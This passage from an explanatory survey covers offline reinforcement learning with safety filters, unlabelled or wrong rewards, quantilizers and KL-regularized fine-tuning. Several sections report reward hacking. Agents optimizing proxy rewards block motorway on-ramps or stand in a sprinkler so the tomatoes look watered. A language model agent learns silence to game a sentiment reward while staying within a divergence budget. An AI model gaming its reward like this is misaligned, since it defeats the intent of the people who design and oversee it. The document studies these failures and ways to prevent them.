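| PointGoal2 | 77 | 79 | 21 |
| PointButton1 | 51 | 28 | 20 |
| PointButton2 | 67 | 31 | 33 |
| PointCircle1 | 156 | 96 | 5 |
| PointCircle2 | 159 | 153 | 44 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| CarGoal2 | 38 | 34 | 16 |
| CarButton1 | 43 | 43 | 22 |
| CarButton2 | 45 | 42 | 22 |

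The comparison is rough because ATAC optimizes for reward, which can lead it towards hazards that a clone would pass less often, and because Haroon and Fleming used a stricter limit of 25 on these tasks. Even so, on about half of the tasks, ATAC trained without the steps that incurred a cost was hardly safer than a clone trained on all the data. Keeping only whole safe runs gave a lower cost on nine of the ten tasks.

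A likely reason is that deleting steps leaves a gap in the middle of a run. If a robot crosses a hazard in five steps, the filter removes those five and keeps the approach and the exit. In theory a pessimistic agent avoids the gap, but a neural network trained on states from both sides of a small gap may estimate values inside it as if nothing dangerous had been removed. If a supervisor instead stops the robot before the hazard, the run has no recorded states beyond it. The hopper data without falls are more like this second case, which may be why pessimism worked better there.

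Haroon and Fleming found a similar pattern within cloning. Policies cloned from safe segments of runs met the limit on 2 of the 15 tasks, while those cloned from whole safe runs met it on 12. They attribute this to safety depending on sequences of actions, such as slowing down and steering around a hazard, which selection by segment breaks up. This does not refute the corollary, which does not cover cloning. A direct test would train ATAC or PSPI on whole safe runs, which neither paper does.

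The main method also needs far less labelling. It learns a safety score from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip looks safer, and ranks whole trajectories by their average score. It then chooses a cut-off by checking 200 randomly drawn trajectories, each labelled only for whether it exceeds the limit. If the check succeeds, the method certifies that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. Otherwise it returns a cautious selection without a certificate. Policies trained to imitate these selections met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as with the filter that needs a label on every trajectory. The labels in the experiment came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people.

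The selections also helped another algorithm, the constrained decision transformer, which takes a cost target as well as a return target. It had exceeded the limit on all eight goal and button tasks, whatever target it received. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections for the four tasks that had them, two of which were goal tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that choosing the data can keep a policy within a safety limit when a safety-aware algorithm alone fails to.

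The same paper shows that training only on safe runs does not always produce a safe agent. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, agents cloned only from runs within the limit still exceeded it. On Swimmer, a locomotion task with a limit of 20, a clone of only safe runs averaged 37. Haroon and Fleming attribute such failures partly to errors in cloning and partly to runs that were only just within the limit, since the clone ends up about as close to the limit as the runs it copies.

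In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) agree that an agent should learn only from safe states, but they argue that the usual constraints of offline RL do not imply safety, because they do not exclude unsafe states from the data. The corollary adds the assumption that the data excludes those states. Lim and colleagues also point out that a policy fitted to safe data can still give some probability to leaving the safe states. Their method therefore learns values that stay close to a safe behaviour policy and extracts the final policy from those values. They report safer behaviour than existing methods, with comparable or better performance.

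### What deletion throws away

Some recent methods still use filtering, but as one of several steps. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the deployment limit, then adjusts the cost labels on the rest before training a sequence model. This filter allows some cost within a trajectory, whereas Li and colleagues deleted every costly step, even when the limit would have allowed it.

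Unsafe runs can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort recordings into a desirable set of safe runs with high reward and an undesirable set of unsafe runs and safe runs with low reward. They score a trajectory by

sum over steps t of γ^t α log[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is typically a clone of the whole dataset and α is a positive constant. Training raises this score for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones, so the policy moves away from the unsafe behaviour instead of never seeing it. Across 38 tasks from the benchmark, they report higher rewards and better compliance with the limits than earlier methods. The approach needs unsafe recordings and a total cost for each run, so it is no help where collecting such recordings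 is the thing to avoid.

An agent trained only on safe data also cannot tell dangerous states from unfamiliar ones. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) describes an earlier safety filter that labels recorded states safe and all others unsafe. The paper instead trains its own filter on both safe and unsafe examples, so that it can steer a robot away from hazards and unfamiliar states while interfering as little as possible with the task.

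Most current research takes the same approach. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that use cost estimates to screen actions, constrain the policy or condition a sequence model. Its own method checks proposed actions for safety while the robot is running. None of the listed methods relies on deleting unsafe steps from the data and then using ordinary pessimism to keep the policy safe.

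## Broader, unlabelled and misleading data

Unlike deleting unsafe runs, adding recordings gives a pessimistic agent more ways to stay inside its data. Whether this helps depends on the reward. Li and colleagues argue that broad coverage improves the best policy an agent can learn from the true reward, but also makes the agent more sensitive to a wrong reward. A large and diverse dataset may therefore be unnecessary or even unhelpful, which contradicts the common advice to make data as exploratory as possible.

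### Three routes to a hospital ward

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a ward through the courtyard, the corridor or the basement, with true returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A sufficiently pessimistic agent takes only routes that its data cover, and uses the data reward to choose among them. The table gives the true return it gets.

| Routes in the data | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
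|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| corridor, courtyard | 0.9 | 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.6 |
| corridor, courtyard, basement | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.2 |

Adding the courtyard raises the return under the true reward and does not lower it under the others, because the corridor is still the worst route available. Adding the basement does not raise the return under the true reward, and lowers it by 0.4 under negated labels.

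The same holds for any agent that solves the constrained problem exactly. New recordings can only add to the set of policies that stay inside the data, so the best true return in the set cannot fall and the worst cannot rise. An agent trained on a particular wrong reward may still do better with broader data. With zero labels and ties broken at random, the average return rises from 0.6 to 0.75 when courtyard recordings are added to the corridor data, then drops to 0.57 when the data cover all three routes.

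Few designers get a reward exactly backwards, but smaller errors can matter too. Suppose the designer forgot how slow the basement lift is, and the labels give that route 0.95. The error is harmless until the data include a trip through the basement. The agent then prefers that route to the courtyard, and its true return falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Something similar probably happened in the locomotion experiments, where wrong labels did more damage on the medium-replay data than on recordings of a single policy.

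### Labelling unknown recordings with zero

Assigning rewards often takes a lot of work, while recordings without them are easy to collect. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that must learn to cut an onion from a few labelled attempts and many recordings of related tasks, such as cutting a carrot. Their simplest method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to 0 by rescaling. They then train an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data. The labelled steps keep their true rewards, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments with zero rewards.

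With the zeros included, a step's average reward in the data is f times its true reward, where f is the fraction of its recordings that have labels. Suppose one in ten recordings has a label on each route. The courtyard then appears to be worth 0.09 and the corridor 0.06, so the agent still prefers the courtyard. But if half the corridor recordings have labels, the corridor appears to be worth 0.30, and the agent takes it instead.

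Yu and colleagues' main theorem compares the learned policy with the average behaviour in the combined data. The learned policy does at least as well as that behaviour, up to a sampling error and a reward bias, and with a bonus for whatever improvement the algorithm finds. The reward bias is

1/(1 − γ) × sum over (s, a) of [d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] × [1 − f(s, a)] × r(s, a),

where d_data and d_π are the shares of time that the recorded behaviour and the learned policy spend on each state-action pair. A positive value is a cost. If f is the same everywhere, the bias is negative whenever the learned policy improves on the recorded behaviour, so the zeros do no harm. This happens when people label a random sample of their recordings.

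The bias is also small when the true rewards for the unlabelled steps are low, as in a dataset with a few good demonstrations and many poor attempts. If the unlabelled recordings are good, the zero rewards are badly wrong, but the recordings raise the average behaviour that the theorem uses as its baseline. Long tasks also favour UDS, because the sampling error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the reward bias grows only in proportion to it. With enough extra data, the reduction in sampling error can outweigh the bias.

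The proof assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data, so it does not depend on the survival instinct and does not establish what happens when some pairs are missing.

### When the zeros are tolerable

Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on the hopper with CQL as the base algorithm. Each row of the table combines 10,000 labelled steps with about a million unlabelled ones. The scores are averages over ten seeds.

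| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled data only | UDS | UDS with reweighting | True labels on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
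| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

In five of the seven rows, UDS comes within eight points of the score with true labels. In the two rows that pair medium with random data, the zeros lower the score by 23 and 29 points. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the agent would have scored higher without the unlabelled recordings.

The last row is the most surprising, since the only positive labels belong to a hopper that moves at random. But the expert steps outnumber the random ones by a hundred to one, so an agent that stays close to the combined data mostly imitates the expert. Results with less expert data support this explanation. UDS scored 81.8 with 100,000 unlabelled expert steps but only 10.0 with 10,000. In the smaller case, training with true labels on all 20,000 steps, expert and random, gave 71.9.

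Yu and colleagues separated the quality of the recordings from the accuracy of the labels even more clearly in a test on four Meta-World tasks (opening and closing a door and a drawer). They filtered the data shared between tasks so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it achieved the goal of the task being learned. UDS labelled all of it as failure. Its average success rate was 21% with the 5% data, where nearly all the labels were correct, and 54% and 57% with the 50% and 90% data, where at least half were wrong. On these tasks, the agent gained more from seeing good behaviour than it lost from the false labels.

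The reweighting in the table comes from an earlier method called conservative data sharing (CDS), which weights each unlabelled step by comparing its estimated value with those of the labelled steps. In the hopper experiments, an unlabelled step at the median of the labelled values gets a weight of one half, and steps with higher values get more. Yu and colleagues show that the reward bias is smallest when the data concentrate on steps that are common both in the labelled data and under the learned policy, and CDS approximates this distribution. CDS improved on UDS in six of the seven rows. The largest improvement was with medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, where the score rose from 9.9 to 33.2.

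### Why a learned reward can do worse

A network trained on the labelled steps can predict rewards for the rest, which is the obvious alternative to setting them to zero. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 labelled expert steps and a million unlabelled medium ones. Over three seeds, UDS with reweighting scored 78.3, plain UDS 64.4 and reward prediction 51.7.

An agent with true labels for all the data scored 64.6, practically the same as with zeros, so these results do not show that zeros are better than correct rewards. An agent that ignored the unlabelled data scored 77.1. The mediocre recordings therefore caused the drop, and reweighting did little more than reverse it. The learned reward lowered the score by a further 13 points. This gap depends on the amount of labelled data. With 20,000 labelled expert steps, the three methods scored 95.5, 99.2 and 96.7.

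Yu and colleagues' explanation resembles the corridor problem, in which a network overestimated the value of a door because no recording showed what lay behind it. A reward predictor can fit its labelled steps closely and still overestimate the reward of other steps, which an algorithm that maximizes reward will then favour. For example, a predictor trained on expert hopping may rate stumbles too highly because its training data contains few of them. Pessimism about unrecorded actions doesn't prevent this, because the stumble was recorded and only its reward was predicted. Zero labels never overestimate the reward, though they can still make a good step look worse than a bad one with a correct label, as in the corridor example.

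Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the learned reward and make it pessimistic too. They train ten reward networks on the labelled steps. In the basic version of their method, each step then gets the label

max(μ − kσ, 0),

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0 this is ordinary reward prediction, and with a very large k it becomes UDS. If the networks predict 0.8 on average for a stumble but disagree with a standard deviation of 0.3, then k = 2 lowers its label to 0.2.

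For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of the form

A/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + B/√(N₀C₀).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, C₀ and C₁ measure how well each dataset covers the optimal policy, and A and B depend mainly on the discount factor and the number of features. Unlabelled data shrink the first term because they show how the world responds to actions, but they don't affect the second because they contain no information about rewards.

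Their experiments used IQL, with 50,000 labelled steps and 100,000 unlabelled ones in the cases below.

| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | Zeros | Learned reward | Learned reward with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
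| walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty improves on the plain learned reward in all four rows. Zero rewards do better than the plain learned reward when the unlabelled data are random, as expected, but fail completely when they come from an expert. That failure seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' score of 95.9 for the hopper with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data. One likely reason is that the unlabelled steps here outnumber the labelled ones by only two to one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, zero rewards also failed when the two were equal in number. The base algorithms also differ.

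The last column is harder to explain. The true reward does worse than the penalized one in every row, so label accuracy cannot be the only thing that matters. IQL may struggle with such mixtures.

The two papers' results also differ on Meta-World. Yu and colleagues report average success rates of 56% for zeros and 41% for learned rewards across the four door and drawer tasks, although on closing the door the learned reward reached 99% and zeros 12%. Hu and colleagues used IQL on the same four tasks, and learned rewards scored 105.5 on their scale, compared with 57.2 for zeros. The better choice therefore depends on the task, the algorithm and the amount of labelled data.

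Overestimated rewards are a concern in language models too. Developers often fine-tune these models on a reward learned from human preferences, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that if the learned reward grows without limit on a response the data do not cover, the fine-tuned model will put all its probability on that response. A large finite error can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the original model gives a response a probability of one in a thousand, and the learned reward overrates it by 10 relative to every other response. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy under the standard formula gives that response a probability of 96%. The paper's guarantee therefore assumes that learned rewards are bounded, and developers commonly clip or normalize them.

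### Exploratory data with correct rewards

Broad data looks much more useful when every recorded step has a correct reward. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had agents explore by controlling simulated robots without a task. They used eight exploration methods and a baseline of random actions, usually for a million steps each. They then computed the correct reward for every recorded step and trained five algorithms offline. One of these, TD3, was designed for agents that gather their own data and has no pessimism to keep it near the recorded data. On the exploratory data, it matched or beat the specialised offline algorithms.

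The corridor example suggests that this is because exploratory data include unrewarded trips through the doors, so training corrects an overestimated value without pessimism.

Exploratory data can also serve several tasks. Yarats and colleagues compared an exploratory dataset for a simulated walker with recordings of an agent learning to stand. They relabelled both datasets with rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping. TD3 scored 106% higher on average when trained on the exploratory data than on the standing data. In a related test, one dataset combined a quarter exploratory recordings with three quarters from a single task. On other tasks, it did almost as well as a fully exploratory dataset.

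*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for teams of agents facing tasks absent from their training data. Adding tasks to the dataset consistently improved performance on unseen tasks, but adding more recordings of the same tasks did not have the same effect.

Broad data can be insufficient even when the reward is correct. In Yarats and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to make a simulated cheetah run stayed well below the best possible speed, probably because exploration rarely reached fast running. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline RL theory, lists a setting in which efficient learning is impossible even though the data cover every policy and the algorithm can represent every policy's value.

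All of this is consistent with Li and colleagues' work. Yarats and colleagues used correct rewards throughout, so their results correspond to the true-reward column of the route table, where more routes never hurt. The warning about diverse data applies to the columns with wrong rewards.

### A scheduling problem where random data win

Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, come closest to testing both halves of the trade-off in one experiment. They studied factory scheduling, in which an agent assigns operations to machines one at a time and tries to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The reward for each assignment is minus the amount by which it delays the projected finish, so the total reward matches this goal exactly. Every schedule for a given set of jobs has the same number of steps, which rules out length bias.

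The training schedules came from simple dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm, from both, or from random choices. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained their own algorithm, which includes the CQL penalty, on each set. With random training data, its schedules took 10.7% longer than the best known ones, compared with 13.1% with data from the genetic algorithm. The random schedules themselves took 28% longer than the best known ones.

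Coverage seems to explain this. The random dataset held 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as the dispatching rules produced. Across eight datasets, those with more distinct pairs tended to give better results (a rank correlation of −0.95 with the excess time), while the average quality of the schedules had no clear relationship with the results. The quality measure comes from *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the policy that generated a dataset affects what algorithms learn from it. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, random data are usually the worst to learn from.

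Van Remmerden and colleagues then removed the favourable conditions one at a time, on a smaller set of problems. The distorted reward counts every delay as −1, whatever its size. The sparse reward arrives only at the end. In the last column, each recorded schedule has a 10% chance of stopping at each step. The table shows excess time in per cent, so lower is better.

| Training schedules | Exact reward | Distorted reward | Sparse reward | Random stopping |
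|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispatching rules | 11.9 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 38.0 |
| both | 11.9 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 33.8 |
| random | 11.6 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 39.1 |

Random data go from the best source to the worst, or tied for worst, under each change. The distorted reward, which is the most direct test of the trade-off, adds 8.9 points to the excess time with random data and 5.7 points with data from the genetic algorithm, as one would expect if learning from broad data requires a more accurate reward. This evidence is only suggestive because results with the distorted reward varied by two to five points between training runs.

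Random stopping removes late states from the data. These problems have about 50 steps, so only about one recording in 200 reaches the end. Because the stopping does not depend on how good a schedule is, it does not create a length bias like the hopper's.

IQL, by contrast, did worst on random data. Van Remmerden and colleagues point out that IQL never evaluates unrecorded actions during training, so it has less to gain from data that show how those actions turn out.

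### Data that work against the task

Li and colleagues caution that a dataset's bias can also conflict with what its user wants, and then even the right reward does not produce the right behaviour. Suppose the hospital robot goes through the basement in every recording, and the rewards are labelled correctly. The labels show that the basement is worth 0.2 but give no information about the courtyard. A pessimistic agent therefore gives the courtyard a low value and takes the basement, which earns 0.7 less than the best route. More recordings of the same kind would not change its choice.

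A less pessimistic algorithm might try the courtyard, but it would be guessing. At a second hospital, the courtyard gate might be locked, so trying it would earn nothing. If the basement recordings from the two hospitals were identical, any algorithm would learn the same policy from them, and that policy could not be best in both. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states the general principle that if the data include no visits to a state the best policy needs, no algorithm can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour there.

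Rare behaviour can be almost as useless as missing behaviour. Suppose the data hold 10,000 trips through the basement and four through the courtyard, and the algorithm subtracts 2/√n from the value of a route with n recordings. The courtyard then scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the basement 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the algorithm chooses the basement. With eight courtyard trips instead of four, it would choose the courtyard. If it applied the penalty at each of ten steps along the route, it would need 494 courtyard trips to do so.

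The way runs are recorded can lead a robot to learn the wrong behaviour even when the intended behaviour is common in the data. Suppose a 20-step task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. In 100 recordings the robot delivers on its fifth step and the recording stops, and in 100 others it wanders for all 20 steps. Nobody has marked the deliveries as terminal. PEVI with β = 0.1 gives the unrecorded steps after a delivery a value of −2.5, so delivering is worth 1 − 2.5 − 0.05 = −1.55, while wandering is worth −0.2. The robot therefore wanders, even though every reward label is correct, because only the successful runs look cut short.

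Yarats and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run forward and relabelled them with the correct reward for running backward. Agents trained on the relabelled data failed at the new task. In another experiment, exploration methods sent a robot arm outside its workspace, where it could earn little reward. Random actions gave better training data because they kept the hand near its starting position. Adding recordings helps only if they include something close to the intended behaviour.

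Li and colleagues also warn that offline RL can pick up social biases in its data, such as gender or racial bias, and that relabelling with a different reward may not easily correct them. They did not test this, but the hospital example shows how it could happen. Suppose a lender's records show only refusals for applicants from one district. An auditor can give those refusals a low reward, but the records still show no other action for these applicants, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps refusing. Adding a few approvals might not be enough, since the algorithm would penalise them for being rare. Li and colleagues recommend thinking more carefully about how to collect data, and ask researchers to document how they gathered and cleaned each dataset so that others can judge whether it is fit for training an agent.

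## Wrong rewards when the agent gathers new data

An agent that practises in its environment can reach situations that the recorded data doesn't cover, as the exploring robot did when it learned to leave the corridor under negated rewards. Earlier behaviour can protect such an agent from a wrong reward only if something other than missing data keeps the agent close to that behaviour.

### Quantilizers

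One way is to limit how much more often the agent takes any action than a trusted source would. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 and called it quantilization. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the imperfect reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the distribution. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always taking the highest-ranked action in the distribution.

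Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps actions with a total probability of q and scales them up to 1, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by any non-negative cost c(a) and adding over the actions gives

sum of Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) c(a).

This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it is at most 100 times.

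The corridor operator slips through a door 1% of the time in each square, and so leaves early in about 3% of runs. If a quantilizer picks whole runs from this operator's behaviour and ranks them by the negated reward, the runs that end early rank highest.

| q | Runs that leave by a door | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0 |

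If each exit counts as a loss of 1, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.3, which is ten times the operator's 0.03 and exactly equal to its bound. A pessimistic offline agent does worse if the data store exits as terminal, because it then exits every time.

The comparison reverses when the trusted behaviour is poor and the reward is uninformative. If all rewards are zero, every run ties, so the quantilizer just imitates the trusted behaviour. It could not have doubled the hopper's score as ATAC did, because it would also have copied the falls.

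The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer decides one step at a time. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains when the bound is useful. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward U and a hidden part I, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, large hidden gains may have offset large hidden losses in the demonstrations. A quantilizer may keep the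 losses and drop the gains, so only pure imitation has a guarantee in this case.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks by cloning only the demonstrations that ranked highest on a wrong reward. In the hopper task, the wrong reward was for leaning forward, while the true score was the usual one for staying up and moving ahead. The demonstrations were 3,835 recorded runs in which people controlled the robot. An agent that practised in the simulator with the leaning reward leaned forward and fell over. A clone of the top 1% of runs did substantially better than a clone of all of them, but more lenient cut-offs helped little. On the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it does not explain the success on the hopper.

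### Staying near the states a reference policy visits

Most current methods penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, and the agent keeps gathering data while it learns. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what this penalty should measure. They assume that the designer's proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

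In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Ordinary drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation that justified the proxy gives no evidence about the effects of doing so.

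Their main theorem bounds the gain in true reward over the base policy. With each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the average of (new share of time / base share of time) − 1 over the state-action pairs the new policy visits. An agent that confines itself to half of the base policy's behaviour, and does everything in that half twice as often, has χ² = 1. If r = 0.6, its proxy gain must exceed 0.8 before the bound guarantees any true improvement. The largest proxy gain possible at that distance is 1, so the guarantee is demanding.

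The theorem applies only if a policy's state-action pairs are all ones the base policy also visits, which is the same condition as zero out-of-coverage cost in offline RL. It also requires the reward to be positively correlated with the true reward, which rules out zero, random and negated rewards. Staying close to the base policy therefore keeps the agent where a roughly correct reward remains accurate, but it does not replace the reward here.

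The usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail, using a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the action probabilities, but glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares visited states detects this drift. Similarly, copying recorded actions failed on the grid because errors that look harmless at each step add up over a run.

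To measure visited states, they train a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and lower the reward for those it classifies as the agent's. They tested this on traffic control, insulin dosing, a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward omitted the political cost of restrictions, and a small grid where standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. In a fifth test, they tuned a language model on a small learned reward model and scored it with a larger one. The table gives median true rewards over five seeds.

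| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, action penalty (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, action penalty (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, visited states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as action penalty |
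| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice for language models. Training on the proxy reward without a penalty had disastrous results on every task. On the glucose task, the penalty on visited states and actions recovered 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the action penalties recovered none of it. On the pandemic task, it recovered only 11%. A version that compared only states did better on the pandemic task but barely beat the base policy on the traffic task, so what to compare depends on the task. For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states and actions.

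The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, as Li and colleagues did on D4RL. A designer without the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of r.

Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance to offline RL superficial. Offline methods deal with missing data, whereas their agent can visit any state but has a faulty reward. Their agent also has to visit an unfamiliar state before the classifier can penalize it, so it may do damage during training. With a zero reward, the best policy under their penalty is the base policy, whereas the survival instinct can improve on recorded behaviour by steering away from places where the recordings end. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline algorithms could prevent reward hacking. Li and colleagues' locomotion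 results suggest that they sometimes can when the data exclude the bad behaviour.

### When the reference is only a learned imitator

For a language model, the reference policy is a network trained to predict what people write, rather than a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent that stays close to such a network may still act differently from the people the network imitates.

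Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training an imitator only ensures that it gives reasonable probability to what people did, not that it gives zero probability to what they would refuse to do.

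A reward-seeking agent can then raise that probability. If the imitator takes an action with probability p, making that action certain adds log(1/p) to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. For a probability of one in a thousand, this is 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the action starts a pattern that the imitator is then very likely to continue, continuing it adds almost no further divergence.

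Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. For any explanation of how the demonstrators behave, and any event that has never happened, there is another explanation that predicts the same behaviour until the event and whatever maximizes the agent's reward afterwards. Both fit the data equally well. If the added instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the alternative about a millionth of the weight it gives the original, and switching to the alternative adds about 14 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator. This bound does not depend on how much training data the imitator has seen. With more data, some of the simplest events are no longer unprecedented, but the simplest ones that remain grow more complex extremely slowly.

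An experiment tested for the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the original model played the student, and a second network rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, the original model predicted more silence. Most of the agent's divergence occurred in the first few turns.

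With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can adopt behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

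The experiment supports the mechanism more than the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one task and six trained agents, having discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theoretical argument needs the best policies for a reward to be simple in general, and the experiment does not show that.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the operator gives it. Suppose three plausible models of a corridor operator give the door a probability of 0, 2% and 5%, and rolling forward the rest. The pessimistic imitator then gives the door 0 and rolling forward 95%, and in the remaining 5% of cases the agent asks a person for help. If the agent stays within a KL budget of this imitator, it is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the real operator, as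 long as the true model is among the plausible ones. Offline pessimism also counts uncertainty against an action, but it lowers values rather than probabilities. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

### Random rewards in language models

The most striking online counterpart to the hopper results comes from mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

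| Reward for an answer | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The wrong answers came from questions on which the model's most common answer was incorrect. Many were close to the right answer, so Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about how close an answer is to the right one.

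Other models responded differently. Some Qwen models write Python code in their answers even though they can't run it, and this behavior also varies between models.

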